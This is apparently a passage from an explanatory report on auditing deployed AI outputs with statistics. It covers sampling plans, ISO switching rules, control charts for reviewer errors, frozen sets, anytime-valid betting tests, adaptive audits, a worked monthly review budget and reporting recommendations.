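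The developer in the running example has too few reviews for this guarantee. At a 2% defect rate, ten batches of 10,000 would require about 28,000 reviews a month, and the samples alone would take 1,320. If the developer runs out of reviews and releases rejected batches anyway, users still get the original 2% defect rate. Withholding the rejected batches would lower the defect rate of the released ones only if some batches were worse than others, and this calculation assumes they are all equally bad.

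The 1.5% limit also assumes that a full review finds every defect. If reviewers miss a fifth of them, a batch with a 10% defect rate before review still has a 2% rate afterward.

### Tightening and relaxing inspection

A developer who audits regularly can adjust the plan as results come in. The international standard ISO 2859-1 does this with three levels of inspection. For one batch size and quality limit, *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a normal plan of 125 reviews with up to five defects allowed, a tightened plan of 125 with up to three, and a reduced plan of 50 with up to three. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises when to switch:

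| Switch | Trigger |
| --- | --- |
| Normal to tightened | Two rejections within five or fewer consecutive batches |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches accepted |
| Normal to reduced | A switching score of at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One batch rejected |
| Tightened to no further sampling | Five batches rejected under tightened inspection |

Under the normal plan above, the score rises by three for each batch that would also have passed at the next stricter quality limit, and resets to zero otherwise. So it takes ten such batches in a row to qualify for reduced inspection.

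The rules react slowly if batches are infrequent. The normal plan accepts 96% of batches with a 2% defect rate and 62% of batches with a 4% rate. If the rate rises to 4%, it takes about six batches on average to switch to tightened inspection, and about seven more to reach the five further rejections that stop sampling. Both stages together take about three months with weekly batches and a year with monthly ones. At a steady 2%, the switch happens only about once in 190 batches.

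*Attribute Sampling Plans* also describes a faster scheme from 1969, which switches to tightened inspection after every rejection and returns to normal inspection after every acceptance. One version reviews 20 items from each batch, allowing one defect under normal inspection and none under tightened inspection. In the long run, it accepts 92% of batches with a 2% defect rate and 28% of batches with an 8% rate. Normal inspection alone would accept 94% and 52%, so the scheme is much stricter on bad batches without using more reviews.

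The previous edition of ISO's standard, ISO (1999), already covered data and records. The new edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), adds a way to skip randomly chosen batches when quality has been consistently good. It applies to a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process. A new model version is arguably a new process, so a developer who replaces the model should start again with normal inspection, and one who replaces it every month would never qualify for the reduced level of inspection.

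### Charting defects and reviewer errors

A control chart shows whether this month's result differs from earlier ones by more than chance would explain. Its limits are usually three standard errors above and below the long-run average. If experts check every flag, 1,000 reviews at a 2% defect rate produce about 16 confirmed defects a month, and the limits are about 4 and 28. The count reaches the upper limit in about four months out of five if the true rate rises to 4%, but in only about one month out of four if it rises to 3%. The chart can detect large changes quickly but may take months to detect a smaller one.

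The developer should chart reviewer errors in the same way. False alarms are easy to monitor because there are many of them. The example's reviewers produce about 29 a month, with chart limits of roughly 13 and 45. If their specificity fell from 97% to 95%, the monthly count would exceed the upper limit about 70% of the time.

A drop in sensitivity is harder to detect. With 20 seeded defects a month, a fall from 80% to 60% would trigger an alarm only about a quarter of the time. Pooling five months of seeded defects would catch the fall more than 90% of the time, but only after it had lasted all five months.

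### Telling a worse model from a stricter reviewer

Suppose reviewers flag 65 outputs in 1,000 this month, up from 45. The model may have become worse, or the reviewers may have become stricter. To tell which, the developer can mix the same set of old outputs, called a frozen set, into each month's work without telling the reviewers. Because these outputs never change, any change in the verdicts on them must come from the reviewers.

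A frozen set shows changes in reviewers' grading more clearly if it consists of borderline outputs rather than a typical mix. Suppose a tenth of sound outputs are borderline, and reviewers flag 30% of those and none of the others. If they start flagging half of the borderline outputs, their specificity falls from 97% to 95%. In a frozen set of 200 sound outputs with the typical mix, the number of flags would rise from about six to ten, which could easily be chance. In a frozen set of 80 borderline outputs, it would rise from about 24 to 40.

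| | Before | Model is worse | Reviewers are stricter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True defect rate | 2% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Flags in 1,000 reviews | 45 | 65 | 65 |
| Flags that experts confirm | 16 | 36 | 16 |
| Flags in the frozen set of 80 | 24 | 24 | 40 |

Having experts check the flags also separates the two explanations, provided the experts' own standard hasn't changed, so they need a frozen set too. The baseline should come from several earlier readings, because outputs chosen after a reviewer flagged them once will usually attract fewer flags the next time, even if nothing has changed. Ideally, the set should go to reviewers who haven't seen it before.

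An automated grader makes it practical for the developer to rerun the whole frozen set after every update. The developer can also compare the current model directly with an old one. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a test for this that is guaranteed to detect a difference in behaviour, given enough outputs, while controlling false alarms. If the same grader judges both models' outputs at the same time, a general change in its strictness affects both.

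No frozen set can show how reviewers handle new kinds of defect, so a new model also needs new seeded items.

### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer runs it once. With twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Checking a growing sample after every few reviews causes the same problem, because each check is another chance for a random run of defects to look significant.

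*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Ordinary methods wrongly found differences between some of the models in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with less than 4% of runs with a single planned check. Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 tasks, and the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of simulations.

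Anytime-valid methods limit the false-alarm rate however often the developer checks the results. An auditor can think of such a method as a bet against the claim that the defect rate is at most, say, 2%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and, after each review, multiplies it by the probability of that verdict at a 4% defect rate divided by its probability at a 2% rate. A defect doubles the stake (0.04/0.02), and a sound output reduces it by about 2% (0.96/0.98).

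If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair and the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that repeated fair bets ever multiply the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the auditor can check the stake after every review and raise the alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

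Five defects within the first 27 reviews would be enough. If the true rate is 4%, the alarm takes around 400 reviews on average. (With fallible reviewers, the auditor can bet on expert-confirmed defects instead, comparing rates of 1.6% and 3.2%.)

Ameur and colleagues used the same principle to build intervals that remain valid at every check. In 99.5% of simulations, the intervals contained the true value at every check, but the final intervals were wider on average than ordinary ones. The guarantee holds only if the model doesn't change and the tasks are drawn independently. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* extends monitoring to a changing system by testing whether every version stays within its own error allowance. The developer must choose each version, its allowance and the bet before the next question arrives.

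### Searching for failures with anytime-valid tests

An auditor who searches for weak spots chooses each output based on earlier results, which ordinary tests don't allow. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply the betting method to this kind of search. They test the claim that the model meets a required accuracy on every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. At each step, the auditor picks a group where they suspect the model is weak, draws a case from it and bets that the model will do badly there. If the claim is true, the bets can't be profitable on average, however the auditor chooses the groups.

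The simplest version always bets on the same failure rate. A better version estimates the failure rate from earlier cases and spreads the stake over different possible starting points, since an auditor may need time to find a weak spot.

In their first experiment, the researchers simulated whether a model correctly answered each of 448 graduate-level science questions. The simulated model met the required accuracy of 85% in biology and physics but had a weakness in chemistry, where its accuracy was as low as 25% in the worst setting and 60% to 77% in the mildest. An automated auditor could check up to 250 answers. Over 100 runs in each setting, the better version detected the weakness more often than the other betting methods, and choosing cases adaptively worked much better than sampling by a fixed rule. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 answers.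 When the model had no weakness, no method reported one.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. It therefore met the required accuracy of 83% on average but fell short in some categories. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories without being told which they were.

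Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. In the first experiment, the fixed sampling rules often passed faulty models because the samples came from the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues also prove that a test can't reliably declare a pass before the auditor has used up a planned search budget, because further searching might still find evidence of a fault. A failure can end the audit at any time.

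The method doesn't estimate the overall defect rate, because the auditor seeks out difficult cases. The experiments used programs as auditors, and Zhou and colleagues leave tests with human auditors to future work. In the running example, the developer could use this method for a separate search and keep the random sample for the monthly estimate.

### A monthly plan for 1,000 reviews

Suppose the developer has promised that fewer than 4% of outputs are defective, and that an expert's review costs the same as any other. The month's 1,000 reviews could be divided like this:

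| Use | Reviews |
| --- | --- |
| First reviews of randomly chosen outputs | 820 |
| Expert second opinions | 80 |
| Seeded defects | 20 |
| Frozen set of borderline outputs | 80 |

Reviewers flag 37 of the 820 outputs. Experts read these 37 together with 43 that the reviewers passed, without knowing which are which. They confirm 13 of the flags and find no defects among the other 43. (Those 43 keep the check blind but are too few to show how many defects the reviewers missed.)

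Reviewers flag 27 outputs in the frozen set, compared with the usual 24, so there is no sign that they have become stricter. They catch 16 of the 20 seeded defects, which makes 80 out of 100 over the last five months. The estimated defect rate is therefore

13/820 ÷ 0.8 = 2.0%.

The 95% interval, which accounts for uncertainty about sensitivity, runs from about 1.1% to 3.4%. The upper end is below 4%, so the developer releases the outputs.

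Under the decision rule written before the month started, the developer releases the outputs if the sample has 16 or fewer confirmed defects, because the interval for the defect rate then stays below 4%. With 27 or more, the estimate itself is above 4% and the developer withholds the outputs. With 17 to 26, the developer draws a second sample and uses an interval that accounts for the extra look. The first sample would lead to release about 83% of the time in a month with a 2% defect rate and about 2% of the time in a month with a 4% rate.

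The decision depends heavily on whether the seeded defects are as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers catch only 60% of real defects, the estimate rises to 2.6% and the upper limit to about 4.5%. The upper limit stays below 4% only if reviewers catch more than about two thirds of real defects.

A developer who also wants to find more defects could use Neyman allocation to take more of the first reviews from outputs that the automated grader flagged.

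### What to report

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They warn that a change to the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. For a sample audit, a useful report would include:

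- the definition of a defect, with the unit counted and the severity classes
- the model version, the dates and the set of outputs that the result describes
- the number of outputs reviewed and each output's chance of selection
- the reviewers' and automated graders' error rates, with the number and source of the reference labels
- the raw counts, the corrected rate and its interval
- the number of times anyone checked the results before the audit ended
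- the decision rule written beforehand, the action taken and the changes that would make the result out of date.

AI developers seem to publish very little about how they audit their deployed products. No major developer appears to have published figures from 2025 or 2026 for the share of deployed outputs its staff review, or for how often it tests its graders against reference labels. OpenAI did report how many engineers reviewed each task in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, but those were benchmark tasks, not answers given to users.

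Developers may be doing much more review than they disclose. Brundage and colleagues say that how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their systems is largely opaque to outsiders. Most outside assessments rely on public information, and when developers give assessors more than that, they can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope and what gets published.
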